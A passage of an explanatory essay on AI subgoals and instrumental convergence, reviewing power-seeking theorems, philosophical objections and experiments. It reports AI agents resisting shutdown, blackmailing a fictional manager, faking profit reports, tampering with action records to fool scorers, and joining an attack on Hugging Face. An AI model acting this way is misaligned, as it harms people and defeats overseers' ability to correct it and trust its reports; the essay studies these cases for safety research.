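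Their main method was activation patching, which replaces part of the network's activity with activity from another position. Patching the squares that pieces would move to later in the best line had an unusually large effect on the suggested move. This is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this varies greatly with the position.

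The positions the network represents aren't necessarily subgoals, since looking ahead in chess also involves predicting the opponent's replies. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that habits learned in training can override the look-ahead, so a network might compute the right continuation and still play a different move.

### Subgoals learned from other agents

A network can also learn subgoals by predicting the actions of agents that have them. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order. Some experts moved around a grid, and others controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The training data contained observations and actions but no rewards or labels for the locations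 the experts were heading for.

In the grid world, a linear probe could still identify the expert's current subgoal from the network's activity. The probe's predictions became more confident as the expert took more steps towards the subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a separate controller for each subgoal. Each controller replaces the activity e in one layer with e + Ue, where U is the controller's weight matrix. Turning on the controllers in the right order made the network visit locations in new orders and complete longer sequences than it had seen in training.

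The subgoal was readable from the middle layers through the last, but the controllers worked best in the middle layers. By the last layers, the network has presumably already turned the subgoal into a specific action. A researcher who tested only the layer where a probe works best could wrongly conclude that the representation has no effect.

In these experiments, the subgoals belonged to the experts. The network represented an estimate of what an expert was trying to do, which it could form without having the same goal itself. When a controller is on, the network does act to reach the location, but at first the researchers chose which controller to turn on.

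They later trained a second network, without labels, to discover useful controllers and decide when to switch between them. Reinforcement learning that chose among these controllers succeeded on tasks with rare rewards where the usual method, which explores one action at a time, failed. So learning to predict behaviour can give a network subgoals that further training can put to use, although in this case people added the part that selects them.

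### Making coffee without goals

Psychologists had a similar dispute about people. Many models of everyday action use a hierarchy of schemas, which are units for familiar routines such as adding sugar. In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, Botvinick and Plaut (2004) instead used a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back in at every step, with no units for schemas or goals. It learned to make coffee and tea by choosing each action based on what it perceived and its record of what had come before. When Botvinick and Plaut disrupted that record, the network made mistakes like those of distracted people and patients with brain damage. They argued that, at least in routine behaviour, goals are by-products that do not cause anything.

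Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, disagreed. In their model, schemas compete for control and goals determine which schemas can replace one another. If the sugar bowl is empty, the model can use a packet, because both serve the goal of sweetening the drink. A network that has only learned which action usually follows which has no such basis for swapping them. They also ran further simulations of the recurrent network and argued that these revealed theoretical problems and a poor fit with human behaviour. They concluded that explicit goals with a causal role are needed to explain people's flexibility.

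Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that their critics had mistaken superficial details of one network for limits of the whole approach. The Sokoban results support this reply, because the DRC is also a recurrent network without built-in goals, and it finds another route when a wall blocks the first. But they also undermine the claim that goals are mere by-products, because changing the DRC's plans changes its behaviour. A network with no unit dedicated to goals can still represent them across many units, where only a probe or a close inspection would find them.

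In two experiments reported in a thesis, *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, people readily adapted routine procedures to changed circumstances, which favours Cooper and Shallice's emphasis on flexibility. The need for goals may also shrink with practice. *The Goal Circuit Model* (Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, 2013) describes a model that combines deliberate control with learned routine, in which learning appears to reduce the need for deliberate control. A test of a finished agent might therefore miss subgoals it used while learning.

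### What a world model shows about subgoals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of long goals with a low enough failure rate, a model of its environment can be recovered from its choices alone. The model gives the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state.

For example, suppose a robot's attempts to grip a cup succeed 70% of the time, and an observer wants to work out this number. The observer gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button and then succeed at most k times in ten attempts, or press a blue button and then succeed more than k times. The robot has to press a button before the first attempt, so its choice is a bet on whether it will succeed more than k times.

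| k | Chance of at most k successes (red) | Chance of more than k successes (blue) | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A competent robot switches from blue to red at k = 7, which suggests a success rate of about seven in ten. With 100 attempts, it would switch at k = 70, which gives a more precise estimate. The observer can repeat this for other states and actions. The goals have to be long, because a goal with n attempts has 2n + 1 steps in Richens and colleagues' count.

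The theorem doesn't show that the agent has subgoals. The recovered probabilities describe what would happen after each action, not which results the agent wants. Yudkowsky's ideal decision-maker has such probabilities but no subgoals. The observer also supplies the goals, including the steps in them, so an agent that completes them may only be following the steps it was given.

The theorem also doesn't show how the agent works inside. A huge table listing the right button for every goal would reveal the same probabilities, even if nothing in the agent calculated them. The theorem does establish that an agent this competent must have information about the consequences of its actions. The agent would need that information to choose good subgoals, but could also use it to pick single actions for the final goal.

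## Judge whether free choice of subgoals leads to power-seeking

According to the danger claim, an agent free to choose its subgoals will try to survive and gain power. The reasoning holds for some agents, but the freedom to choose subgoals matters less than Hinton suggests. Concluding that an agent will take power away from people, rather than just avoid shutdown, requires further assumptions about what it wants.

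### Why the same subgoals suit many final goals

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies they will have unless someone deliberately counteracts them. These include protecting themselves, protecting their goals from modification, and acquiring resources. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), which appeared on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. Survival and resources aren't part of that goal, but the robot can't win games while it is off, and more computing power would help it win more.

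The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis is that some subgoals would help achieve many different final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. He combines it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can't assume that a very intelligent agent will want what people want. Bostrom discusses five convergent subgoals and admits exceptions to each.

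| Subgoal | Why it helps with most final goals | When it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent can keep working towards its goal | A copy of the agent could do the work instead |
| Keeping its final goals | The agent will go on acting for its present goals | Others will cooperate only if the agent changes its goals |
| Knowledge and intelligence | The agent makes better decisions | The agent can get reliable advice more cheaply |
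| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same materials | Development costs more than it saves |
| Resources | Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project | The agent can't use them, or rivals already hold them |

The reason for keeping final goals is the least obvious. An agent that wants paperclips can predict that it will stop making them if someone reprograms it to want stamps. That is a bad result by its present standards, so it has a reason to prevent the change. This argument applies only to final goals, since an agent should change its subgoals as it learns.

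Resources can be useful even to an agent with narrow interests. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use material from elsewhere to build defences for the planet, or to build computers that work out how to run the planet better.

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no drive to fill out their tax returns, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. Survival is a subgoal in the same sense, so the agent should give it up when it stops being useful. The chess robot should accept being replaced by a better player if its goal is for games to be won, but not if its goal is to win them itself. A small difference in the wording of an objective can reverse the prediction about whether an agent will resist replacement.

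### A choice between shutdown and a junction

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument for finite Markov decision processes, the kind of task for which a table of states and actions can be an optimal policy. A very small example can illustrate the paper's main idea.

An agent can go left, which shuts it down for good, or right, which leads to a junction with three doors. Each door leads to a different end state, where the agent stays forever. Only the reward for the final state counts, and shutdown also has a reward, which may be high or low.

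Suppose the four rewards are 10, 7, 4 and 1, but we don't know which state has which reward and have no reason to favour any arrangement. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of the 24 possible arrangements. In the other 18, the best state is behind one of the doors, so the optimal policy goes right in three cases out of four. With 99 doors, it would go right in 99 cases out of 100.

The general proof works by swapping rewards between states. Whenever shutdown is the best state, swapping its reward with that of another end state makes the other state best. Every arrangement of rewards that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours avoiding it. Turner and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, at least as many arrangements favour ending up somewhere else as favour any particular terminal state. This holds whenever the agent could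 stay in at least one other state.

They also define the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the value of the state under the best policy, and γ is the discount. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state itself, because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The factor in front converts a discounted total into a reward per step. If each reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of a single reward, and the junction has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three.

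"Power" here means having good options. It doesn't have to involve other people, and the optimal policy doesn't always choose the state with more power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action keeps three end states within reach and another keeps two. The second action is optimal two thirds of the time, because the first would be a detour.

### Avoiding shutdown without a subgoal of survival

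The optimal policy in the small example can be a table that lists "go right" for the starting state. The agent doesn't need to represent shutdown or aim to survive. The theorem is about which actions are optimal, so it applies equally whether or not the agent sets subgoals.

If avoiding shutdown earns more reward, training can produce an agent that avoids it by habit. Taking away the agent's ability to choose subgoals would not change which action earns more reward. This undermines the idea that freedom to choose subgoals is the source of the danger.

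Subgoals could still make the problem worse. An agent that aims to survive can look for another way to avoid shutdown when the usual one fails, including in situations that no habit or table covers.

Turner and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state and acts optimally, which real agents rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the optimality assumption. It covers any rule or training process that turns some setting, such as a reward function, into a decision. Suppose we can rearrange each setting that leads to shutdown into n settings that avoid it, without counting any setting twice. Then at least n times as many settings avoid shutdown as lead to it. In the small example, n is 3, which again gives three cases out of four.

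The new condition is very easy to meet. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a rule meets it while ignoring rewards and picking an end state at random. In the small example, such a rule would also end up behind a door three times out of four, though it isn't seeking anything. A rule that always chooses shutdown does not meet the condition. The result is therefore mostly about how many outcomes lie on each side of a choice. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will be easier to redirect towards different outcomes and so will show stronger tendencies of this kind. They also warn that a trained agent may not be trying to maximise the reward its developers used to train it.

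Developers don't pick rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but say it may still be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad examines what the argument would have to establish to support fears of a catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

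- Power would help with a wide range of final goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- They will probably pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Even if power is useful, agents won't necessarily pursue it. Thorstad says he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. And most people who do pursue money or influence wouldn't try to take over the world.

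A defender can reply that an AI may not have those other values. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for an intelligent agent that cares only about counting grains of sand. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably have somewhat undesirable goals, but he points out that this isn't enough to support the catastrophic claim, since a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea also has an undesirable goal. The claim requires agents that care far too little about human disempowerment, or that want something else so much that it outweighs everything else they care about.

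Hinton worries that a system could read its goal too literally, which is one route to such an agent. Thorstad takes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours to test drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by now an old model, whether it would do this, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That fits Hinton's view that a really smart system would understand what people meant. However, a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act, and a model could understand a value without acting on it. How agents have acted when they had something to gain is better evidence.

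A system may also learn the wrong goal from its training. In one experiment that Thorstad discusses, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests when keys were plentiful. He argues that such mistakes become less likely as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations, and that no known example comes close to an error that would lead to a catastrophe. That is true of the examples he gives, but his claim that mistakes will become less likely is a prediction, and it needs to hold for agents with much more opportunity to do harm.

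### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Turner and colleagues move quickly from the claim that agents avoid shutdown to the claim that they accumulate resources at the expense of others, a step they call a conjecture. Thorstad objects that the argument for catastrophe depends mostly on that step. An agent behind one of the three doors has avoided shutdown without taking anything from anyone. An agent with a benign goal, such as saving the whales, would also want good options.

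His next objection is a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland," a set of 27 states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep in slightly different ways. The agent can move between these states or stay in one, but it can never leave Dreamland. There are now 30 end states, 27 of them in Dreamland, so by the same counting argument the optimal policy enters Dreamland in nine cases out of ten. If the argument is right, designers could make agents safe by adding pointless states. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all 27 states as equivalent to shutdown, then counting states is not a good way to predict what it would do.

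A defender's best reply is to count only differences the agent cares about. An agent with a goal in the outside world values every kind of sheep-counting equally, so Dreamland counts as one state and the answer goes back to three cases out of four. This rescues the prediction for such agents, but it assumes something about what they want, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed to need almost no such assumptions.

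Thorstad's last objection is that a rearrangement of an agent's values may never have been a realistic possibility. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of arrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Likewise, at the junction, if training produces an agent that prefers to shut down on request 95% of the time, it will still do so 95% of the time when there are 99 doors instead of three.

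A defender can accept all of this and reply that nobody knows the true percentage. That is a reason to measure it, since it can't be derived from the theorem.

### When goals are random

Two other philosophers asked what follows if an agent's goals really are random. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, found that some biases remain, including one towards choices that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D. If each outcome's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the coin toss is the best option 29% of the time, slightly less than the third expected without a bias. The coin toss averages two values, so it is less likely to be extremely good.

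Gallow also found that agents are biased towards keeping their present desires, as Bostrom expected. According to Thorstad, Gallow's agents may also tend to keep their options open, but Gallow doubts that this would lead them to disempower people. Getting rid of people could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Bostrom would reply that people can also threaten an agent's plans and are made of material it could use. Which consideration matters more depends on the agent's goal and on how easily people could stop it.

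Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the original argument. He considers agents that maximise expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and whose preferences are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. On his simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every set of outcome probabilities that the other does, and some more. He proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends the agent's options in every direction, as more money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

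Survival roughly fits this definition. A surviving agent could usually do nothing and bring about the same result as if it had been destroyed, but it also has other options.

Gallow had warned that some definitions make the claim that power is useful true but uninteresting. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively with no downside, it is obviously useful. Tarsney replies that his results also have implications for choices that do involve a downside. An agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that extends its options in every direction.

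But real choices usually open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can predict the choices of random agents in every case. A version of his example has four possible outcomes and two kinds of power. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. The table gives the expected utility for two agents that value each outcome at either 0 or 1.

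| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with anything except one outcome | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Happy with only one outcome | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while the one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. Without knowing more about their goals, we can't rank the positions by power in a way that predicts what both agents will do.

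This problem mostly disappears when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Both agents in the table would want that. So the prediction is strongest for an agent with a realistic chance of overpowering everyone else, and much weaker for one in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

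Even then, power for one agent need not come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that they would go along with any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents fight over power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney also doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. He says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about, which is hard to dispute, but he doesn't argue that the chance is that high.

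### Whether an agent has reason to keep its goals

Gallow's results support goal preservation, an item on Bostrom's list that other philosophers reject. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and giving up a goal doesn't violate this requirement. The agent could have been doing everything the goal required before the change, and afterwards it no longer has the goal, so it isn't failing to pursue it.

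For example, an agent might want paperclips and make them all morning, then switch at noon to wanting and pursuing stamps. It always pursued the goal it had at the time, so it is hard to say when it was irrational.

A defender of Bostrom can reply that when the agent decides whether to make the switch, it still wants paperclips and can predict that switching will lead to fewer of them. If it always picks the action it expects to produce the most paperclips, it will refuse. In a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one commenter says the dispute seems to be about the word "goal". The commenter worries about agents that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, whatever we call that.

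The reply seems right for agents that judge every option, including a change to their own goals, by its effect on what they currently want. But being good at finding means to ends doesn't guarantee that an agent judges options this way. A system could competently pursue whatever goal it has and be indifferent to someone replacing that goal. If such systems are possible, an agent's skill at achieving goals is not enough to predict that it will resist correction.

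### What makes the prediction stronger or weaker

The small example shows how much depends on the objective and the situation. In the next table, each reward is independent and equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Each percentage is the probability that the best policy avoids shutdown.

| Change to the example | Avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| The agent cares only about the next state (γ = 0) | 50% |
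| The agent discounts each step by half (γ = 0.5) | 63% |
| Half of all attempts to avoid shutdown fail and earn 0 | 38% |
| Resisting shutdown costs the agent 0.5 | 27% |
| Resisting shutdown costs the agent 1 | 0% |

**Horizon.** An agent that cares only about the next state has no use for the doors beyond the junction. In the two rows with a discount, the agent receives the reward of whichever state it is in at each step, including the junction. The probability is then 0.5 + γ/4, so it rises towards 75% as the agent gives more weight to the future. An assistant whose objective is complete when it sends an email in the next minute has little reason to care whether it is still running tomorrow, while an agent maximising a company's profits over ten years has much more.

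An open-ended objective, such as "win as many games as possible", always leaves an agent more to do. A limited one, such as "win this game", does not, but it may not be enough to make the agent stop. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that must make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there really are 32, and keep acquiring resources for more checks.

Suppose success is worth 1, the agent is 99% sure that it has succeeded, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The next three checks are worth 0.009, 0.0009 and 0.00009. If there is no penalty for checking and the agent has nothing better to do, it will never stop checking. If each check carries a penalty of 0.0005, it will stop after two. A limit on the objective therefore works much better when combined with a penalty for continuing.

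**Competing values.** In the table, a strong enough objection to resisting shutdown removes the tendency to resist. The numbers illustrate Thorstad's point about the bank. But the objection has to be part of what the agent wants and outweigh whatever the agent could gain. Tarsney notes that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. Competing values are therefore reassuring only with evidence that training has produced them.

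**Available power.** When failed attempts earn nothing, the probability in the table is 75% multiplied by the chance of success. With 99 doors it would be 99% multiplied by that chance, so even a huge range of options can't make up for poor odds of reaching them. But this assumes the agent loses something by failing. If a failed attempt only led to the shutdown that would have happened anyway, the probability would return to 75%, however small the chance of success.

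## Check that argument against what agents have done

According to the argument for instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals will try to survive and gain resources. Since 2025, AI agents have sabotaged shutdown scripts, blackmailed fictional managers and attacked a real company. Some of this behavior supports the argument. But an agent may also avoid shutdown because it misread an order, or collect passwords because one unusual task required them.

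| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal specific to the task | Finding out how a test's scoring works | The agent tries other routes when one fails, and stops when the task no longer requires it |
| Convergent subgoal | Avoiding shutdown, collecting passwords | The same, in many tasks that have little else in common |
| Neither | Misreading an order, acting out a familiar story | The behaviour disappears when someone clarifies the order, or continues when it serves no goal |

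A single choice can't show which of these explanations is right. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a small language model chooses between KEEP and STOP in made-up shutdown scenarios. The paper treats KEEP as behaviour that resembles self-preservation, not as proof that the model has a motive to survive.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

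The best-known shutdown experiment comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. As Thorstad explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they gave 13 models a list of maths problems and a command for fetching the next one. Partway through, a message warned that using the command again would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

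The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction was to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

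*The Law of Stop* (2026) gives a higher maximum of 97%, for models explicitly told to allow shutdown. The difference may depend on where the instruction appeared. According to BlueDot, which published a small replication, Palisade found more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) than when it was in the user's message.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda looked for the cause. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro in which the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown halfway through would lose them. They ran each version 1,000 times.

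| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Advance instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the model submits its answers | 100% |

The 7% is not comparable with Palisade's figures, because Palisade counted only successful sabotage, while Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediately running the command as non-compliance. Their figure therefore includes attempts to save the results or submit early, as a conscientious employee might on hearing that the computer was about to restart.

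With the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, in 500 runs each. In BlueDot's replication, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none with Google DeepMind's. Even 1,000 runs without a failure don't rule out a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. All of these models date from 2025.

### Ambiguous instructions and subgoals

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the resistance came from ambiguous instructions and not from a "survival drive". The models had avoided shutdown when it threatened the task, but in the most informative version for this question, shutdown came after the maths and they accepted it. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would presumably have kept resisting.

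But an agent with survival as a *subgoal*, as Bostrom describes it, would have stopped resisting too. So the experiment is evidence against a survival drive, but it doesn't settle whether the models worked out for themselves that they had to keep running.

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected similarly that the model may realise that avoiding shutdown is useful and still care more about an explicit instruction. The commenter also doubted that developers could write an instruction against every convergent subgoal in advance. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, the model reasons that shutdown would stop its current task. In the general kind, training has made it inclined to preserve itself whatever the task. The researcher thought the narrow kind was enough to explain the results. The commenter answered that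 the narrow reasoning is the worry, because a capable agent can repeat it for almost any task.

I think the commenter is right about what the argument predicts, and the researcher is right that an experiment with one task can't show that the reasoning carries over to other tasks. The experiment does show that a clear instruction can outweigh whatever reason these models had to keep running.

The models may also have misinterpreted what people wanted. Without an advance instruction, 33% of Gemini's failures to comply included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With an advance instruction to allow shutdown, Gemini failed to comply less often, but 89% of those failures included this speculation. A model that interprets the puzzle as getting around the shutdown also interprets that aim as one people gave it.

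### Blackmail in a fictional company

Hinton and Bengio both cite a different experiment, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A model working for a fictional company can infer from emails that a manager plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the manager in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a deliberately extreme version, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the manager's life.

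Nobody told the models to survive or to use blackmail. They had to connect the two facts themselves, so this is better evidence of a self-chosen subgoal than the maths test, in which a message pointed directly at the obstacle. But the scenario's designers supplied a threat, a deadline and a secret that could be used to stop the threat. The 96% is the rate at which a model used blackmail in that situation, and it doesn't measure how often a model in an ordinary office would look for a chance to do so. *The Law of Stop* likewise says that such experiments show the behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

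In some versions, the model's goal did not conflict with the company's plans, and the model faced only the threat of replacement. Models still sometimes resorted to blackmail, and explicit instructions against harmful behaviour did not fully stop it. Ambiguity about which order to follow is a much weaker explanation here than in the maths test.

Fiction contains plenty of machines that fight for their lives, and a model that has learned to continue stories could still be acting out a familiar one. Survival would then not be a subgoal, just as it would not be if models had copied human drives, as Bengio thinks they may have.

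A 2026 study from the University of California gives some support to the idea of a copied drive. Models in the study acted to preserve *other* models, and did so more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario (Fortune, 2026). The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from human data, in which people protect relatives and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Preserving another model doesn't obviously help an agent with its own task, unless the agent needs that model's help.

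*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model decides whether new software should replace old software, once in the role of the old version and once in the role of the new one. If the model invents switching costs when it would be replaced but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement, it is favouring itself. This is a good way to detect bias because only the role changes, but it doesn't establish whether the model has worked out that survival is useful or has picked up the bias from people.

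Results from many scenarios are less likely to depend on the details of one story. *The Law of Stop* mentions a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios that threaten a model's survival, in which models chose unethical ways to preserve themselves. In a related case study, financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the original data and denied it when questioned. But since every scenario in the benchmark threatens the model, it can't show how often models adopt survival as an aim in work that doesn't mention it.

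### Newer models on the same test

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) had scored zero on the blackmail test. According to The Next Web (2026), part of the method was to train the models on stories in which fictional AI characters face similar threats, choose differently and explain why. This result fits the idea that the blackmail came from stories. But the model could also have derived a subgoal for itself, which the training then outweighed with good reasons not to blackmail anyone.

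A zero on this test may not predict much about behavior in other situations. Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to the test could greatly reduce blackmail without improving scores on a broader assessment that the training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) also describes the original scenarios as fictional ethical dilemmas, and newer models have had a year to encounter them.

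A rerun by a different team, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), had a similar limitation. It tested models from several companies on the blackmail scenario and on one about corporate espionage. Every model refused to spy. In the blackmail scenario, they mostly refused or ran out of space partway through reasoning that looked like a refusal. The paper aimed to test whether a new prompting method reduces harmful behaviour, but the models showed almost none, and it recommends using harder, less public scenarios.

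*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four other kinds of failure in frontier models: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. None of these obviously helps a model survive. An evaluator who tests only for convergent subgoals could miss all of them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents did serious harm in a real setting, not a fictional scenario. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which each had to exploit a specified weakness in a target program and retrieve data as proof. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning on behalf of METR, an organisation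 that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as specified. They had found another way to work out the data they needed, but believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. So they wanted to know how the scorer worked, and hoped to find clues on Hugging Face. The table shows why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

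| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was there | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60%, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer. This subgoal is specific to the task, and the evidence for it is stronger than in the laboratory experiments. Nobody had suggested it, and the instructions ruled out any approach other than the specified weakness. The agents tried several ways to get a passing score at the same time. One coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face might be connected to the test's target programs. It seemed to drop the idea when others found no connection, although its run may have ended.

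The subgoal was also based on a mistake. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents got their answers, so the agents could have passed with the data they already had. An agent that chooses its own subgoals can therefore do serious harm by misunderstanding its task, even if it doesn't want power for any other purpose.

The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials come closer to what Bostrom predicted. Some agents reasoned that general capabilities would be useful to the whole group, even when they saw no benefit for their own task. But all these agents were taking the same kind of test, so the incident doesn't show that agents with very different final goals would seek the same resources.

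The agents don't seem to have been trying to survive. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from the result. Other agents often recruited volunteers with little computing budget left, but one agent with a very large budget also agreed to end its run early, reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". This is consistent with Bostrom's exception for agents whose work a copy could carry on, and it is evidence against a strong drive to keep running.

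At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents said they wanted to fool the automated scorer. They rarely discussed hiding from people, although the tampering looks like an attempt to escape human oversight and false records would mislead people too.

The sorting of these reasons may be unreliable, because another AI model did it and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully. The 700 agents' choices were also not all independent. A quarter of the agents in the table were acting at least partly on another agent's assignment, and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases. About 95% of the attackers were instances of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available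 model, running with its filters against cyberattacks switched off.

A single rate can also mislead, because the share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. The 700 that joined were 58% of the agents that used the message board. Over 90% joined among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and these had already spent hours among others looking for ways to cheat. Among all the agents that OpenAI launched, many of which never found the board, the share was under 4%, assuming that "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

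### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident the same month, while testing seven models on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
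| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

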